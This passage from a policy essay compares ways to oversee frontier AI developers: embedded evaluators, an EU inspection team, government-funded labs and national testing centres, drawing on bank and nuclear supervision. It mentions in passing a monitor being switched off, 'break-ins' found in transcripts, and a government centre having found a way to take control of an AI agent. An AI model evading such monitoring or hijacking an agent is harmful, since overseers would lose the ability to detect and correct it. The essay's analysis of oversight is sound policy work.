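The accord's signatories could adopt much of this without waiting for a law. They could pay into a common fund and let somebody else assign the auditors. With only six companies, the pool of auditors would be small and an auditor might soon be assigned the same client again, but the client wouldn't have chosen the auditor. The accord currently resembles Gujarat's old system, except that it doesn't require anyone to send the report to the regulator.

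### Evaluators with an access badge

In September, Amodei asked all the leading developers to accept "embedded evaluators", outsiders with access similar to an employee's, and committed Anthropic to doing so. *Anthropic wants to slow AI down* (Vonk, 2026) describes the offer as a desk, an access badge and a laptop, and gives METR as an example of a suitable evaluator. Anthropic already published safety reports hundreds of pages long, but Amodei admitted that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, Ball, 2026).

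*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators by November. The essay proposes five principles for legislation: embedded evaluators, risk assessments, testing and auditing, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and a slower pace of development at the frontier. Amodei therefore wants embedded evaluators in addition to auditors.

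An evaluator who works on site can see problems that the company didn't think to report. Someone with an employee's access could have searched Anthropic's transcripts for break-ins in June, without waiting for the company to suspect anything. They could also ask an engineer directly why a monitor was off, without lawyers editing the answer.

A law could strengthen this voluntary arrangement by letting a regulator appoint the evaluators and by guaranteeing their access and their right to report what they find.

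Hungary wants the EU to provide the inspectors. Its informal discussion paper, published in October, proposes a Frontier AI Safety Team (FAST) of EU experts, according to Bede (2026). They could join a project while the developer was still building and testing a model, assess its risks and, if necessary, slow or stop the work. Hungary's science and technology minister, Zoltán Tanács, promoted the idea before a meeting of EU ministers on 1 December. He said that Amodei had made similar proposals but that governments had to take them up because companies' voluntary pledges weren't enough.

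FAST could act quickly, which matters if a training run goes wrong outside working hours. But its experts would be judging their own risk assessments, so a developer would need a fast way to appeal. The bigger obstacle is that most leading developers build their models in the United States, and it is unclear how far the AI Act covers a model before release. The EU would probably need a new law that made access a condition of selling in Europe, or an agreement with the American government. Tanács has called for an international agreement on safe development.

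### What resident bank examiners missed

American regulators have kept examiners inside the largest banks for decades, with mixed results. The best evidence for close supervision is *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020). Supervisors spend more time on the largest banks in each Federal Reserve district, so a bank can get more attention than a similar bank elsewhere just because its neighbours are small. Banks that got more attention had less risky loans and steadier results, and they didn't grow more slowly. But the study measures supervision in general, so it can't show how much permanently stationing examiners inside a bank adds.

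Wells Fargo is the best-known failure. In 2016 the bank paid $185 million in penalties because its staff, under pressure to meet sales targets, had opened perhaps two million accounts without customers' permission. Its main regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), had examiners on site throughout. The OCC's 2017 review found that the examiners had known in January 2010 of 700 whistleblower complaints about staff gaming the sales targets. The lead examiner raised the complaints with the executive in charge, who replied that the number was high because the bank's culture encouraged people to complain. The review found no evidence that the examiners then investigated the cause.

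The examiners had the access they needed and asked the right person, but they failed because they accepted a reassuring answer. An evaluator at an AI company could easily do the same, particularly if the answer came from a friendly colleague who knew far more about the system.

Inspectors can come to share the outlook of the company they inspect, which is what people usually mean by capture. The finance professor David Beim looked for it at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York after the 2008 crisis and found supervisors who deferred too readily to banks. One employee said that capture had set in within three weeks. A common remedy is to rotate inspectors. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission normally limits resident inspectors at nuclear power plants to seven years at one site. AI companies change so fast that a much shorter limit might make sense for them, though each new inspector would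 need time to learn the systems.

Rotating inspectors won't help if their employer is the cause of the leniency. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) studied American banks that federal and state supervisors take turns examining on a fixed schedule. Federal supervisors downgraded the same banks almost twice as often as state supervisors did. The study found no sign that state supervisors were lenient because they hoped for jobs at the banks. The gap had more to do with their concern for the local economy and, in part, their smaller resources. A government that sees its AI companies as national champions might be lenient out of similar economic concern, even if its inspectors are honest.

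### Experts appointed by government

A government that can't recruit enough specialists can appoint some for a particular case. In the EU, the Commission must consider experts' recent contracts with developers before appointing them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes a more permanent arrangement for the United States.

It criticizes Executive Order 14409, which set up the voluntary federal testing framework. Under the order, national security officials write a secret benchmark of hacking ability and decide which models reach its threshold. The government then asks to see those models for up to 30 days before the developer releases them to its first "trusted partners", such as infrastructure companies. The director of the National Security Agency sets the standard and makes the final decision on whether a model meets it, so no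 outside expert can catch a mistake.

The Federation of American Scientists would give the assessment to federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. These centres already have secure buildings, cleared staff and experience of AI and cybersecurity. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't depend on the developers' money. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.

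This would solve the problem the Gujarat trial exposed, though it would take some extra time. But the centres depend on the government's money, and they might hesitate to tell the agency that funds them that its benchmark was poor. The work would also be classified, so the public would have to trust a finding it couldn't read. The proposal is most convincing for tests of hacking ability, where publishing the details could help attackers. It is less suitable for checking claims a company makes to its customers.

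### Government testers and their governments

Government staff can have legal powers that a private auditor lacks, and they don't depend on the developer for their next contract. If they know an industry well, they can also judge where to look. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), by the researchers behind the Gujarat trial, reports a second experiment there, in which the regulator roughly doubled its inspections at randomly chosen plants. The extra visits did little to reduce average emissions. The paper estimates that visits the regulator chose itself cut pollution about three times as much as random ones would have, because the regulator already had a good idea of which plants polluted most.

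The US testing centre, CAISSI, has little money to build up that knowledge. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Brundage and colleagues estimated that continuous oversight of one company would cost several million dollars a year, so the centre could afford to oversee perhaps two or three companies. It has also lacked stable leadership. One director lasted only days in April, the next resigned after a few months, and the head of its parent institute is now filling in.

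The centre's independence is also in doubt. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, had reported in October that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, who runs science and technology policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director.

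Some people think the change could bring the centre more influence and money. Critics fear that officials will soften its findings to please the industry. There is no public evidence that this has happened, but the White House has an interest in the results. Trump has asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing", and a damaging test result would suggest that it wasn't working.

The centre has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August Congress began asking why. Outsiders can't tell whether the centre still tests models as thoroughly as it did in 2025, when it found a way to take control of ChatGPT Agent. A developer could still truthfully advertise that the government had tested its model. The centre's access to models is of little use to the public if nobody outside the government learns the results.

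Britain's AI Security Institute has published awkward results, including its failure to verify OpenAI's final safeguards for GPT-5.5. But it can't insist on access, so pressure from another government can lead to it losing access even though it is independent of the companies. In 2026 the Trump administration asked developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute before release, according to a Telegraph report cited by Reuters and carried in The Straits Times. The administration had reversed the request by October. It isn't clear whether the request was why Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute.

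The EU's AI Office has the legal powers that the British institute lacks, but it is short of people. In June, 40 of its staff worked on AI safety, about as many as Britain once had inspecting Huawei alone, and they have to deal with every developer of general-purpose models on the EU market. In late 2024 the Office advertised for a lead scientific adviser to make sure that its evaluations are scientifically sound, but the post stayed empty well into 2025. Outside experts can do much of the testing, but the Office needs enough specialists of its own to choose the tests and notice when an expert's report is weak.

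The AI Office is also part of the European Commission, which both negotiates trade with the United States and decides whether to fine American developers. The Trump administration has already tied tariffs to the EU's technology rules, so even if the Office's experts carried out a sound evaluation, the Commission could delay acting on it until a trade deal was safe. Delaying would be harder if the Office had to publish its main findings, without the trade secrets, by a fixed date.
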